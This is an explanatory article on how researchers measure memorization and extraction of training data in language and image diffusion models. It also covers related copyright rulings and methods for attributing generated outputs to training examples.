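At equal size, the diffusion model reproduced far fewer addresses than the left-to-right model. However, the test favors the left-to-right model, which is trained to continue a text from its beginning. A diffusion model might reproduce more addresses if the prompt also included the text after the address. Luo and colleagues' definition allows blanks anywhere in a text, but this comparison did not use that option.

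The counts also can't be compared with the results for books. By the formula above, a 50% chance in 10,000 attempts requires a p of about 0.007%, far below the 0.1% cutoff in the book study. An email address is also much shorter than 50 tokens, and a model can sometimes guess one from a name in the message.

### Images from diffusion models

In 2023, the teams of Carlini and Somepalli each reported that diffusion models sometimes replicate their training images. A training image's caption takes the place of the 50-token prompt. A researcher gives the model the caption, generates several images from different random noise, and compares each one with the original.

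Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Dori*, used this test to check whether developers can remove a memorized image from a finished model. They worked with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and a published list of 500 captions that lead it to copy training images. Their main results cover the captions that produce almost pixel-perfect copies. They generated ten images per caption and counted the original as memorized if at least one had an SSCD similarity to it above 0.7.

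Before any attempt at removal, the model reproduced 98% of these images. Earlier researchers had selected the captions because they led to copying, so this figure is not a general copying rate. Kowalczuk and colleagues then applied two existing methods, NeMo and Wanda, which set to zero the weights they identify as most involved in copying. Given the same captions, the model then reproduced few or none of the images, which suggested that the methods had worked.

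The researchers next bypassed the captions and directly adjusted the lists of numbers that Stable Diffusion converts them into. In 50 small steps, they searched for values that helped the model remove noise from the original training image.

| Method of removal | Images reproduced with the caption | Images reproduced after the search |
|---|---|---|
| NeMo | 20% | 99% |
| Wanda | 0% | 72% |

Most of the images were therefore still stored in the weights. The two methods had mainly broken the connection between the caption and the image.

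Because the search used the original image to adjust the numbers, the search itself could have supplied the image. Kowalczuk and colleagues tested this by running the same search for training images that the model had not memorized. In 50 steps it reproduced at most 2% of them, and forcing the model to produce an arbitrary image took more than 500 steps. The memorized images were much easier to recover, which is good evidence that the model already contained most of the information needed.

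They also found that several different sets of numbers could lead to the same memorized image, and that these activated different parts of the network. This helps explain why deleting a few weights was not enough. A more thorough method, which worked better, repeatedly searched for numbers that still produced the image, then retrained the whole model not to respond to them.

These results come from an older model, which Kowalczuk and colleagues chose because no other model has a comparable public list of memorized images. They note that newer generators memorize less because their developers remove more duplicates from the training data. To test a newer model, a researcher would first have to find out which images it had memorized, and a search could find none just because it used the wrong captions.

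## When does reproduced text show memorization and not mere predictability?

A model that completes a passage from its training corpus may have memorized the passage, or the passage may be so predictable that any good model would complete it. An extraction test run only on text from the corpus cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Some researchers respond to this problem by counting even short matches as memorization. Cooper and colleagues name four such studies, from 2023 to 2026, in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*. The best argument for counting short matches is that much of the text people worry about is short. A phone number takes only a few tokens, so a test that requires a 50-token match would miss it. Other researchers take the opposite view, arguing that models can complete text that wasn't in their training data, so reproducing a passage is weak evidence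 of memorization.

### Deleting a passage and training again

Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, tested whether a model has to see a passage in order to complete it. (This is a different team from the one behind infini-gram and OLMoTrace.) They:

1. trained a model on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web text;
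2. gave it the first 25 tokens of every training document, and recorded each case in which it produced the next 25 exactly;
3. deleted those 50-token sequences from the corpus wherever they occurred;
4. trained a new model from scratch on the rest and repeated the test.

The original model with 1.6 billion parameters completed about 152,000 sequences. After the researchers deleted completed sequences from the training data, new models of various sizes still completed up to 40% of the deleted ones. The researchers then removed any stretch of text that shared even five consecutive tokens with a completed sequence. The share fell to about 1%, and a larger proportion of the remaining completions was text that a model can continue by following a pattern, such as counting in Roman numerals.

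Near-duplicates in the corpus probably explain the 40%, so it is weaker evidence against extraction tests than it looks. Liu and colleagues searched the corpus for text resembling a random sample of the surviving sequences and found near-duplicates of every one. These had stayed in the corpus because the first round of deletion removed only exact matches. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the design with a small OLMo 2 model and found that the sequences the model completed included many software licenses and other boilerplate, which tends to circulate in many slightly different versions.

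Liu and colleagues also showed that someone could exploit this gap. They took a recent social media post that the models could hardly have seen and created as many as 2,000 damaged copies, replacing about half the tokens with random ones at different positions each time. The copies shared only short runs of tokens with the post. After a little extra training on the copies, even a model with 500 million parameters reproduced the post word for word.

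But together the damaged copies contained the post, so the training data did supply the text that the model produced. The experiment therefore shows a weakness in definitions of membership that rely on exact runs of words, which developers often use to check whether test questions have leaked into a corpus. Liu and colleagues report finding no completion that went beyond reconstructing similar text or continuing a recognizable pattern.

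### Bits per parameter

*How much do language models memorize?*, by Morris and colleagues, measures memorization through compression. A language model can compress text, encoding a passage with generation probability P in about −log₂ P bits. Suppose a passage takes 100 bits with a reference model that represents general knowledge of the language, and 30 bits with the model under test. The tested model then holds about 70 bits of information about that passage in particular. Text that the reference model predicts equally well, such as the value of 2 to the 100th power, counts as generalization.

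To find the most a model can store, the researchers trained small models on random sequences, which offer nothing to generalize from. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn from 2,048 possibilities, so it contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits. As they added sequences, the total a model memorized rose and then leveled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

At that rate, a model with 8 billion parameters could hold 3.6 gigabytes. Llama 3 8B trained on about 7 terabytes of text, roughly 2,000 times as much, so it cannot have memorized most of its corpus. But it could still have memorized more than 13,000 books the length of *The Great Gatsby*, even without compressing them.

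The estimate also depends on the experiment. Morris and colleagues measured capacity in models with at most 20 million parameters, hundreds of times smaller than Llama 3 8B. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) followed their approach but had models memorize random labels, and got about 0.8 bits per parameter.

To study extraction, Morris and colleagues trained models on increasing amounts of deduplicated web text and prompted them with the first 32 tokens of 64-token sequences. Models trained on very small sets could complete every training sequence. As the training set grew, the completion rate fell until it was almost the same as for held-out text. The researchers conclude that once a deduplicated corpus is large enough, generalization explains all successful extraction.

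This is a good argument against assuming that every completed passage is memorized. However, it applies to the average passage in a corpus without repetition. Real corpora contain many copies of popular works, so the argument gives no reason to doubt that Llama 3.1 70B memorized *Harry Potter*.

### Short prompts for long quotations

Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, look instead at how much the prompt has to supply. Their score is

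compression ratio = tokens in the passage / tokens in the shortest prompt that produces it

In one test, a passage counts as memorized if the ratio of its length to that of the shortest prompt found to produce it is above 1. The reasoning is that such a prompt is too short to have supplied the whole passage. To find the prompt, a program starts with five random tokens and keeps changing them to make the passage more likely. It tries again with one token fewer if the model produces the passage, and with five more if it doesn't. The resulting prompts are mostly gibberish.

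The method's main advantage is that developers can't easily evade it. A company can instruct a chatbot not to give famous quotations, or train a model to stop answering certain questions, without removing the text from the weights. Schwarzschild and colleagues taught a model facts about invented authors, then trained it to forget some of them. After 16 steps of the second training, the model could no longer complete any of the forgotten answers exactly, but the program still found short prompts that produced a considerable share of them.

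They also checked the method on text that the models could not have memorized. With the Pythia models, no random string and no sentence from news articles published after training had a ratio above 1, while almost half of a set of famous quotations did.

Cooper and colleagues nevertheless found a false positive. For Llama 2 13B, they found a 14-token prompt for hockey player Wayne Gretzky's 17-token line "You miss 100% of the shots you don't take", a ratio of 1.21. They also found a 22-token prompt for a 23-token remark that basketball player Jalen Brunson made in the 2026 NBA Finals, years after the model's training ended, a ratio of 1.05. The prompt for Brunson's remark included several of its words, which the method allows.

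This counterexample is weaker than it looks because Cooper and colleagues had loosened the rule for success. Schwarzschild and colleagues require the model's most likely continuation to match the passage exactly. Cooper and colleagues accepted an average probability of 0.9 per token, because the published program often reported success with prompts that didn't produce the exact text. With that average, the model would produce a 23-token remark exactly in only about 9% of attempts. A cutoff slightly above 1 would also exclude Brunson's remark, but researchers would then need a principled way to choose the cutoff, as they do for the other extraction tests.

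### Scoring text the model cannot have memorized

Cooper and colleagues propose setting the cutoff by running the same test on passages that were not in the training corpus. To show why this is needed, they ran a deliberately bad test in which they asked the chat version of OLMo 2 32B to repeat passages word for word. The model reproduced 70.1% of 3,000 passages from its training corpus and 70.6% of 3,000 passages from outside it, so the first figure is not evidence of memorization.

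Their procedure has four steps:

1. Choose the passages to test, along with matched controls, which are non-members with the same source, format and length.
2. Choose a false-positive rate, α, which is the highest acceptable chance of wrongly claiming that a non-member is memorized.
3. Score every control, normally by its generation probability.
4. Score each tested passage in the same way, and claim memorization only if it scores above the threshold that the controls set.

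The threshold comes from a quantity called the conformal p-value. With N controls,

p = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high as the passage) / (N + 1)

and the researcher claims memorization if p is no greater than α.

Suppose there are 99 controls and α is 5%. If two controls score at least as high as the tested passage, p is 3/100, or 0.03, and the researcher can claim memorization, but if five do, p is 0.06 and the researcher cannot. The passage therefore has to score strictly higher than the fifth-highest control. If no control scores as high as the passage, p is 0.01, the lowest possible value with 99 controls. A researcher who wants a false-positive rate of 0.1% needs at least 999 controls.

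If the tested passage was not in the training data and is of the same kind as the controls, it is in effect a hundredth control. It is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 5% chance of landing in the top five. This holds for any distribution of scores, which is useful because generation probabilities can differ by dozens of orders of magnitude.

The guarantee covers one passage at a time, so someone who tests 10,000 non-members with a false-positive rate of at most 5% should expect up to about 500 false claims.

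### Ten tokens or fifty

OLMo 2's training corpus is public, so Cooper and colleagues could check which passages it contained. They took 5,000 passages from Wikipedia articles dated between January 2021 and December 2023, when the training data end, and 5,000 controls from articles dated 2024. They gave OLMo 2 32B the first 50 tokens of each passage and checked whether its greedy continuation matched the next 10 or 50 tokens.

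| Length of match | Members that match | False-positive floor | Floor as a share of the member rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% | 24% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% | 5% |

The floor is the false-positive rate, estimated from the controls, of counting every exact match as memorization. At 10 tokens, 377 of the 5,000 members match, but predictability alone would produce about 92 matches. A study that tested only members would have counted all 377 as memorized. The comparison doesn't show which of the matches are due to predictability.

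At 50 tokens, 37 members match, as does one of the 5,000 controls. The formula adds one to both the count and the total, so the estimated match rate for controls is 2/5,001, or about 0.04%. Even this is too high, because the matching control turned out to contain text from the training corpus.

A 10-token test finds more matches than a 50-token test, but it finds less memorization when both are held to the same false-positive rate. Cooper and colleagues compared the two lengths using generation probabilities instead of greedy decoding, with the false-positive rate set at about 0.1%. At 10 tokens, some controls were so easy to complete that the threshold was a probability of 0.95. At 50 tokens, it was 0.0000089, or one success in about 112,000 attempts. After they subtracted the false-positive rate, 1.06% of members cleared the threshold at 10 tokens and 2.64% at 50.

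Short strings can still provide evidence of memorization. If a model assigned a high probability to someone's phone number, suitable controls would be phone numbers from similar documents outside the corpus. These would probably have very low scores, so a correct ten-digit number could easily exceed the threshold.

Matched controls also help explain the experiments that seemed to count against extraction. Under Cooper and colleagues' definition, a deleted sequence whose near-duplicate remains in the corpus is still a member, so completing it can be a sign of memorization. A sequence of Roman numerals would score no higher than other sequences of Roman numerals, so the test would not show whether it was memorized. Morris and colleagues were already making a matched comparison when they compared training text with held-out text. They found almost no difference, and so no evidence of memorization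 for that kind of text in those models.

Cooper and colleagues also criticize both teams for not removing near-duplicates of training data from the text they treat as unseen. The criticism applies well to Liu and colleagues' figure of 40% but less well to their stricter deletion, since removing every five-token overlap eliminates many near-duplicates, and hardly any completions survived. Morris and colleagues started from a collection whose makers had already removed duplicates, then removed sequences identical in their first 64 tokens. Some near-duplicates may have remained, but the team had clearly tried to avoid the problem.

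### Memorized but out of reach

An author is more likely to ask how much of one book a model has memorized than how much of Wikipedia. To measure this, Cooper and colleagues matched books from Llama 3.1's training data with books by the same authors published after the training data cutoff. They scored overlapping passages from each book, as in the study of 200 books. They set each book's threshold at the highest score of any passage in its matched control, excluding quotations of older text. The conformal guarantee doesn't apply, because overlapping passages share most of their words and a single book is not a random sample.

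| Book | Matched control | Share above the threshold | Share above 100,000 times the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Da Vinci Code* | *The Secret of Secrets* | 68.5% | 55.6% |
| *The Hunger Games* | *Sunrise on the Reaping* | 53.3% | 46.4% |
| *We Were Eight Years in Power* | *The Message* | 31.3% | 28.4% |

These results are for the 70-billion-parameter version. In a fourth book, Joseph Finder's *Killer Instinct*, only one passage cleared the threshold.

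The thresholds were between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹. A probability of 10⁻²¹ for 50 tokens works out to about 38% per token, which is higher than the model's per-token probability on any 50-token stretch of new prose by the same authors. A passage with that probability is therefore evidence of memorization, but nobody could obtain it by repeated prompting. A 95% chance of seeing it at least once would require about 3 × 10²¹ attempts, which would take nearly seven times the age of the universe at a thousand attempts per second.

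Cooper and colleagues therefore separate memorization from realistic extraction. They now call a passage extractable only if it clears the memorization threshold and the model would almost certainly produce it within a stated number of attempts. For *The Da Vinci Code*, 68.5% of the text clears the threshold, but only 12.3% has at least a 95% chance of appearing word for word within 100,000 attempts. Allowing up to five changed tokens raises the 12.3% to 18.7%.

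The limit of 100,000 is only an illustration, and repeated sampling isn't the only way to extract text. The search used in the near-verbatim test can find some improbable passages with about as much computation as generating 20 samples. The extractable share of a book therefore depends on the method as well as the number of attempts.

### How far to trust the controls

A control can contain text that the model has seen. *Sunrise on the Reaping*, for example, repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", which was almost certainly in the training data. Such a passage scores high and raises the threshold, so the test misses some memorized text but doesn't produce extra false claims of memorization. In the book comparison, one overlooked quotation could set the threshold for a whole book. Cooper and colleagues removed only passages that they could trace to earlier sources on the web. This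 was sensible, because mistakenly removing an author's new sentences would have lowered the threshold and produced too many claims.

A poor match between the controls and the tested text is more worrying. If the controls are harder to predict for reasons other than memorization, the threshold is too low and the true false-positive rate exceeds the stated one. Wikipedia articles from 2024 may describe people and events that OLMo 2 had never encountered, which could make them harder to complete than older articles. Llama 3.1 may know the characters and plot of *The Da Vinci Code* from reviews as well as from the book. This knowledge could push a few passages over the threshold, but it probably doesn't explain most of the result, since 55.6% of the book clears a threshold 100,000 times as high.

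Sometimes no closely matched control text exists. For example, there are no new Sherlock Holmes stories by Arthur Conan Doyle to compare with the old ones. Cooper and colleagues suggest using other recent mysteries, or English prose in general, and reporting clearly what the controls were. The comparison then supports only the weaker claim that the stories are more predictable to the model than modern mysteries are.

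A passage that falls below the threshold may still be memorized, because a prompting test can miss memorization. Morris and colleagues could extract nothing from some of their models by prompting. Yet a simple test based on how well the model predicted each text could distinguish texts in the training data from other texts with a score of 0.97, where guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.

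### Does the model contain a copy?

More than a hundred pending lawsuits allege that generative AI infringes copyright. Most concern copying works for training, and a growing number concern outputs. Until November 2025, courts had paid little attention to whether a trained model is itself a copy of the works it has memorized. That month, courts in Munich and London gave opposite answers. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) compares them.

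GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters and composers, sued OpenAI over song lyrics that ChatGPT reproduced. The Munich Regional Court ruled that memorizing the lyrics created a copy in the model under EU copyright law, and that the lyrics in the outputs also infringed. The decision is under appeal. In Getty Images v Stability AI, the High Court in London held that Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of Getty's photographs. The court noted that the model's weights do not directly store the pixel values of training images, and that a single image has only a limited effect on the weights.

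The two rulings don't directly contradict each other, because the courts applied different laws to different kinds of model and had different evidence. But the London court's technical points would not settle, for every image, whether the model contains a copy. A compressed file doesn't store a picture's original pixel values either, and Lemley and Cooper point out that people would still call it at least a partial copy. The effect of a typical image on the model may also be a poor guide to exceptions, such as the training images that Stable Diffusion reproduced almost pixel for pixel in the experiments with captions.

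No American court has decided the question. Several have dismissed the broader claim that a model is an infringing derivative of everything in its training data. The US Copyright Office considers anything contained in a model's weights a fixed copy, though it cites no case in support. Under the Copyright Act, a work must be "fixed" in a physical object stably enough for people to perceive or reproduce it from that object. Congress wrote this with deterministic machines in mind, but a language model may produce a work on one attempt and something else on the next.

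Lemley and Cooper expect American courts to take a functional approach, in which a model contains a copy of a work only if extracting the work is straightforward. By this test, Llama 3.1 70B probably contains a copy of the first *Harry Potter* book, because a short prompt produces nearly the whole text and the result is repeatable. It probably doesn't contain a copy of *Sandman Slim*, because thousands of attempts failed to extract any significant part of that book.

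The hard cases are works that appear only after hundreds or thousands of varied attempts. Lemley and Cooper tentatively conclude that the model then holds the ingredients of a copy but not the copy itself. They compare the model to Microsoft Word, which contains no novels even though a user can type any novel into it. They acknowledge that the comparison is imperfect. A memorized passage with a probability of one in 1,000 may be far more likely than any single alternative, and a search for the most likely continuation may then return it every time. Whether the model contains a copy could therefore depend on which search program an expert witness uses.

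Many passages that count as memorized in the scientific sense would fail this legal test. Generating most of the above-threshold text in *The Da Vinci Code* by sampling would take far more than thousands of attempts, so a court that followed Lemley and Cooper might find that the model contains no copy of that text, even though the weights contain information about it.

Haviv and colleagues question whether extraction reveals much about the contents of the weights. They compare it to reconstructing what a person is looking at from a brain scan, which requires a separate program to interpret the signals. Lemley and Cooper reply that extraction involves no such program, because the model under test generates the text. The prompt could still supply some of the content, as it did in the test where a model had to repeat passages, and matched controls can detect this.

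Whether a model's weights contain a copy of a book matters most to companies that publish the weights, because every download would make another copy. A company that keeps its model on its own servers would make far fewer. Courts can also order the destruction of infringing copies. A developer could respond that the copy is trivial because users can't easily reach it, or that it is fair use. In 2025, federal judges in California found that Anthropic's and Meta's training of their models was fair use. Lemley represented both companies in those cases at some point, though he had no clients as of July 2026. He and Cooper think the functional approach is the most likely outcome under current law but unsatisfying as policy.

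## Which training examples changed a given output?

Every generated sample depends on the training set, though most are not copies of a particular training example. An artist may want to know whether a model could have produced a picture without training on her paintings, even if the picture reproduces none of them. A search for similar images can't answer this question because, as *What If This Source Had Never Been Used?* (2026) points out, resembling a training image is different from depending on it.

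### Retraining without an example

The leave-one-out comparison gives a definition of influence, which *Attributing HOW, Not Just WHICH* (2026) writes as

influence = V(output; model trained without the example) − V(output; model trained on everything)

V can be any number that describes a model's behavior on the output. A common choice is the loss, the error that training is meant to reduce. For a diffusion model, this is the error in its noise predictions. If the loss on a generated picture is higher when the model is trained without the example, the example helped the model produce the picture.

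With diffusion models, researchers can also compare the pictures themselves. Two models trained separately on the same data tend to produce nearly the same picture from the same starting noise. Serrà, Goswami and colleagues (2026) show in *Training Data Attribution in Diffusion Models via Mirrored Unlearning and Noise-Consistent Skew* that this still holds when the second model trains without a random 40% of the images. If removing a chosen set of images changes the picture much more than random removal does, those images influenced it.

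Retraining a model once for every training example, leaving out a different one each time, would take too long. In *GUDA*, Murata, Takida and colleagues (2026) retrained a small image model ten times, leaving out a different CIFAR-10 class each time, which took about 207 hours. At that rate, doing the same for each of the 50,000 training images would take more than a century.

It is cheaper to use each trained model for many comparisons. Suppose a researcher trains 100 language models, each on a random half of a corpus. Any given document is in the training data of about 50 models and missing from the other 50, so the same 100 models provide a comparison for every document. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues' score for text, called counterfactual memorization, is this kind of comparison:

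memorization of x = average accuracy on x of models trained with x − average accuracy on x of models trained without x

If models trained on a document predict 90% of its tokens correctly and models not trained on it predict 30%, the document scores 0.6. For a polite, predictable email, both figures might be 85%, and the score would be 0. A low score can also mean that near-duplicates remained in the corpus, as with the notices about stock options, or that the models failed to learn the document.

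A researcher can measure a document's influence on another text by comparing the same two groups of models on that text instead. This effect is usually much smaller, so random differences between models easily hide it. Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2023) write in *Intriguing Properties of Data Attribution on Diffusion Models* that such methods need thousands to tens of thousands of models.

### The influence function

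An influence function estimates the effect of leaving out an example without training another model. As Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, recount, the idea comes from the statistics of the 1970s, and Koh and Liang adapted it to deep learning in 2017. Suppose training has found the parameters θ that give the lowest average loss over n examples. At that minimum the slope of the average loss is zero. The derivation then goes as follows:

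1. Give one training example, z, a little extra weight ε. Training should now minimize the average loss plus ε × L(z), where L(z) is the loss on z.
2. The extra term tilts the surface. It adds a slope of ε∇L(z), where the gradient ∇L(z) lists how fast the loss on z changes with each parameter.
3. Find how far the minimum moves. The Hessian, H, is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, which describes how fast the slope changes as the parameters move. A small move Δ changes the slope by about HΔ. The new minimum is where this cancels the tilt, so Δ = −εH⁻¹∇L(z).
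4. Multiply the move by the gradient of the loss on the output, z′. The loss on the output changes by about −ε∇L(z′)ᵀH⁻¹∇L(z).
5. To remove z, take away the weight it had in the average, which means setting ε to −1/n.

The result is

change in the output's loss without z ≈ (1/n) × ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

For example, a model with one parameter, θ, might draw numbers from a bell curve centered at θ with a fixed standard deviation of 1. Its loss on a number x is ½(x − θ)² plus a constant. If the model trains on 100 numbers with an average of 5, the best θ is 5. At that value, the gradient of the loss on x is 5 − x, and the Hessian is 1.

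Suppose the model generates 6, and one of the training numbers is 9. The gradients are −1 and −4, so the formula predicts that removing the 9 would raise the loss on the output by (1/100) × (−1) × (−4) = 0.04. Retraining this model without the 9 means averaging the other 99 numbers, which gives θ = 4.96 and a true rise of 0.041.

| Training number | Estimated rise in the loss on the output 6 if removed |
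|---|---|
| 3 | −0.02 |
| 5 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.01 |
| 9 | 0.04 |

The training example 6 is identical to the output but has only a quarter of the influence of the 9, which shifts the center of the curve further toward the output. The 3 has negative influence, because the model would be more likely to generate 6 without it. If the output is itself a training example, the same formula estimates how much training on that example changed the model's loss on it. The estimate is 0.16 for the 9 and zero for a 5, so the 9, an outlier, is the most heavily memorized.

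The formula is much less reliable for deep networks. It assumes that training reached a true minimum and that the loss curves upward in every direction. Sindlinger and colleagues note that developers rarely train networks all the way to a minimum, and that the loss is often flat or curves downward in some directions. If the loss is completely flat in one direction, the Hessian has no inverse. Researchers can fix this by adding a constant to the curvature, but the formula then no longer estimates the effect of leaving one example out.

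Even the true leave-one-out effect is hard to measure in a deep network. It varies with the random choices made during training, and it may not reflect the combined effect of a group of examples. The effect of a single example also tends to shrink as the training set grows.

The Hessian is also far too large to compute. Zheng and colleagues' model for CIFAR images has 35.7 million parameters, so its Hessian would have more than a quadrillion entries. All practical methods therefore approximate or avoid it.

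### How researchers grade the estimates

Since the methods are approximations, researchers check them against retrained models. For one check, the linear datamodeling score (LDS), they train models on many random subsets of the data and record V for a given output under each model. They then predict each value by adding up the attribution method's scores for the examples in that subset. The LDS is the rank correlation between the predicted and recorded values, so 1 (or 100%) is perfect and 0 means the predictions are useless.

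Suppose three training images have scores of 5, 2 and −1. The method predicts 7 for the subset with the first two images, 4 for the first and third, and 1 for the second and third. If the retrained models' values are in the same order, the correlation is 1. If the lower two are swapped, it is 0.5.

In *Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models by Unlearning Synthesized Images*, Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues (2024) object that the LDS assumes influences add up. Duplicates break this assumption. If removing either of two copies of a photograph leaves the output unchanged but removing both changes it, no pair of scores can predict all three results.

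Wang and colleagues prefer to remove the top-ranked examples, retrain, and measure how much the output changes. This is closer to what people want to know, but it requires training new models for each method tested. It also checks only the top of the ranking, whereas the LDS uses all of it.

### TRAK, and a change that shouldn't have helped

TRAK, which Park and colleagues introduced in 2023, makes gradients small enough to store. It multiplies each gradient by a matrix of random numbers. In Zheng and colleagues' main experiments, this reduced 35.7 million numbers to 32,768 while roughly preserving how closely any two gradients point the same way. If φ(z) is the compressed gradient for z and Φ is the table of compressed gradients for the whole training set, the score for diffusion models is

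score of z = φ(z′)ᵀ (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ φ(z)

This score has the same form as the influence function, with ΦᵀΦ in place of the Hessian. Averaging the scores from several trained models can reduce the effect of chance.

*The Journey, Not the Destination* (Georgiev, Vendrow and colleagues, 2023) applied TRAK to diffusion models one generation step at a time. On CIFAR-10 and MS COCO, a collection of captioned photographs, TRAK predicted the behavior of retrained models throughout generation, while CLIP and pixel similarity did not. Removing the images that TRAK ranked highest changed the output distribution more than removing the most similar images did.

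Georgiev and colleagues also found that training images with negative influence could look like the output. When their model generated a picture of a horse, the horse took shape between about steps 650 and 500 (the steps count down to zero). After that, the training images with the most negative influence also showed horses. They suggest that by then no training image could steer the picture away from being a horse, so the influential images were those that affected details such as the horse's color.

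Zheng and colleagues then discovered, partly by accident, that a change the derivation doesn't justify raised the LDS in every setting they tried. They replaced the loss, which is the squared error of the noise prediction, with the squared size of the prediction, ignoring the real noise. These are the results for generated images, using 100 noise levels. CIFAR-2 and ArtBench-2 are two-class subsets of datasets of small photographs and paintings, respectively.

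| Method | CIFAR-2 | CIFAR-10 | ArtBench-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel similarity | 5.4% | 2.6% | 2.7% |
| CLIP similarity | 4.0% | 1.7% | 8.7% |
| TRAK | 15.9% | 10.3% | 20.0% |
| D-TRAK (the unjustified version) | 25.7% | 16.1% | 26.5% |

D-TRAK also did better than TRAK in a test that removed training images. Zheng and colleagues removed the 1,000 training images that each method scored highest for a generated CIFAR-2 image, then retrained the model and generated the image again. The median CLIP similarity between the old and new images was 0.881 for D-TRAK and 0.943 for TRAK, so removing the images D-TRAK chose changed the output more. But D-TRAK's correlations are still low, so it predicts only a small part of how a model changes with its training data.

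*Diffusion Attribution Score* (Lin, Tao and colleagues, 2024) offers a partial explanation. The loss compares each model with the data, but the aim is to compare the two models with each other. Suppose the real noise at some pixel is 3, the full model predicts 2 and the retrained model predicts 4. Both have a squared error of 1, so the loss is the same even though the prediction has doubled. D-TRAK's measure uses the squared predictions, which are 4 and 16, so it detects this change, but it would miss a change from 2 to −2. Lin and colleagues' method, DAS, is based on the squared difference between the two predictions, which detects both changes. They report a higher LDS for DAS than for D-TRAK.

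### Unlearning the generated image

Another approach is to make a finished model forget a training image and see whether it can still produce the output. That would take a separate run for every training image, so Wang and colleagues reverse the roles. They:

1. adjust the model to increase its loss on the generated image, with a penalty for changing weights that matter to the training data;
2. compute the loss on every training image before and after the adjustment;
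3. rank the training images by how much their loss rose.

The influence function helps explain why this can work. The formula is symmetric in z and z′, so, to a first approximation, forgetting the output raises the model's loss on a training image as much as forgetting that image would raise its loss on the output. In the one-parameter model, the 6 and the 9 affect each other equally.

Wang and colleagues tested this on a model trained on 118,287 MS COCO images. For each of 110 generated pictures, they removed the 500, 1,000 or 4,000 images that each method ranked highest and trained a new model from scratch. With 4,000 removed, the loss on the picture rose by 0.0098 for unlearning, 0.0096 for D-TRAK, 0.0081 for the best image-similarity search and 0.0071 for TRAK. Random removal raised it by 0.0035. Unlearning was only slightly ahead of D-TRAK by this measure, and removing D-TRAK's top-ranked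 images changed the pixels of the regenerated pictures more. Without the penalty in the first step, unlearning did no better than random removal.

Serrà and colleagues' version, MUCS, keeps training the model on real images while making it forget the generated one. It stops when the model handles the generated image about as badly as an untrained network would, which prevents wider damage. It also measures the change in each training image's loss relative to the size of that loss, and adds identical noise to every image. Using identical noise mattered most. When they used different noise for each measurement, their main score on MS COCO fell by 19%.

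Liu, Serrà and colleagues (2026) returned to gradients in *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution*. Their method, TID, estimates how much removing a training image would change the model's noise predictions around the generated picture. They also trained a small network, TIDE, to reproduce TID's rankings from the image model's internal activity. TIDE takes milliseconds per picture, less than the time needed to generate one.

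Both teams generated 20 pictures, removed the top 2% of training images for each, retrained the model, and compared the new pictures with the originals. The AUC in the table is the chance that a picture changes more after this removal than after removing the same number of random images, so 0.5 means no better than random. The figures are Liu and colleagues' averages over four measures of image similarity.

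| Method | CIFAR-10 | ArtBench-10 | MS COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP similarity | 0.613 | 0.590 | 0.704 |
| DINO similarity | 0.631 | 0.567 | 0.731 |
| D-TRAK | 0.671 | 0.720 | 0.711 |
| DAS | 0.762 | 0.804 | 0.733 |
| MUCS | 0.870 | 0.850 | 0.738 |
| TID | 0.835 | 0.889 | 0.783 |
| TIDE | 0.858 | 0.850 | 0.748 |

The newer methods are clearly better than similarity searches on CIFAR-10 and ArtBench-10. On MS COCO the gap is small, and a DINO search does nearly as well as MUCS. The DINO search ranks first on one of the four measures, CLIP similarity between the old and new pictures, with 0.811 against 0.788 for TID. This may be because removing lookalikes changes a picture's subject, which CLIP similarity mostly reflects.

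Like the D-TRAK results, Liu and colleagues' experiments with TID suggest that what a method measures matters more than how closely it follows the exact derivation. Using the loss in place of the model's output lowered the CIFAR-10 score by 9.3%, while restoring the correction terms from the exact derivation changed it by only 0.3% in either direction.

There are reasons to be cautious about the rankings. Wang and colleagues' method scored between 0.51 and 0.55, close to random, when Serrà and colleagues tested it, although it had narrowly beaten D-TRAK in its own paper. Wang and colleagues designed it for models that take text prompts, which the CIFAR-10 model does not, and Serrà and colleagues adjusted its settings only on CIFAR-10. Serrà, who works at Sony, co-wrote both papers with the new test, so independent results would be useful. Images are also removed for 20 pictures at once, so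 one picture may change because of images removed for another.

Serrà and colleagues found that the top-ranked training images from any two attribution methods seldom overlapped by more than 35%. Two methods can disagree this much and both pass the removal test if there are many different sets of training images whose removal would change the picture. But if royalties were divided by attribution, the choice of method could determine who gets paid. Liu and colleagues warn that attribution scores alone don't establish copying or a right to compensation.

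### Removing a whole group

Many practical questions are about groups, such as all the works of one artist or all 100 copies of a photograph. Adding up the scores of individual examples can give the wrong answer, for the same reason that duplicates cause problems for the LDS. Murata and colleagues' method, GUDA, instead makes the model forget the whole group, then measures how much the generated picture's approximate log-probability falls.

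To make the model forget a group of images, the program adds noise to an image from that group and trains the model to restore images from outside the group that could have produced the same noisy image. A second part of the training keeps the model's predictions for the remaining images unchanged. The training runs once per group, and the altered models can then be used for any number of pictures.

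For 2,048 generated CIFAR-10 pictures, Murata and colleagues checked how often each method named the same most influential class as full retraining did.

| Method | Agreement with retraining | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| GUDA | 72.7% | 2 hours |
| DAS | 71.6% | 35 hours |
| CLIP similarity | 66.2% | Under a minute |
| D-TRAK | 60.9% | 31 hours |
| TRAK | 11.8% | 31 hours |
| Full retraining | | 208 hours |

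GUDA's main advantage over DAS is speed, since their agreement scores differ by only about one percentage point. CLIP similarity also did well here, probably because a generated horse usually depends most on the horse class.

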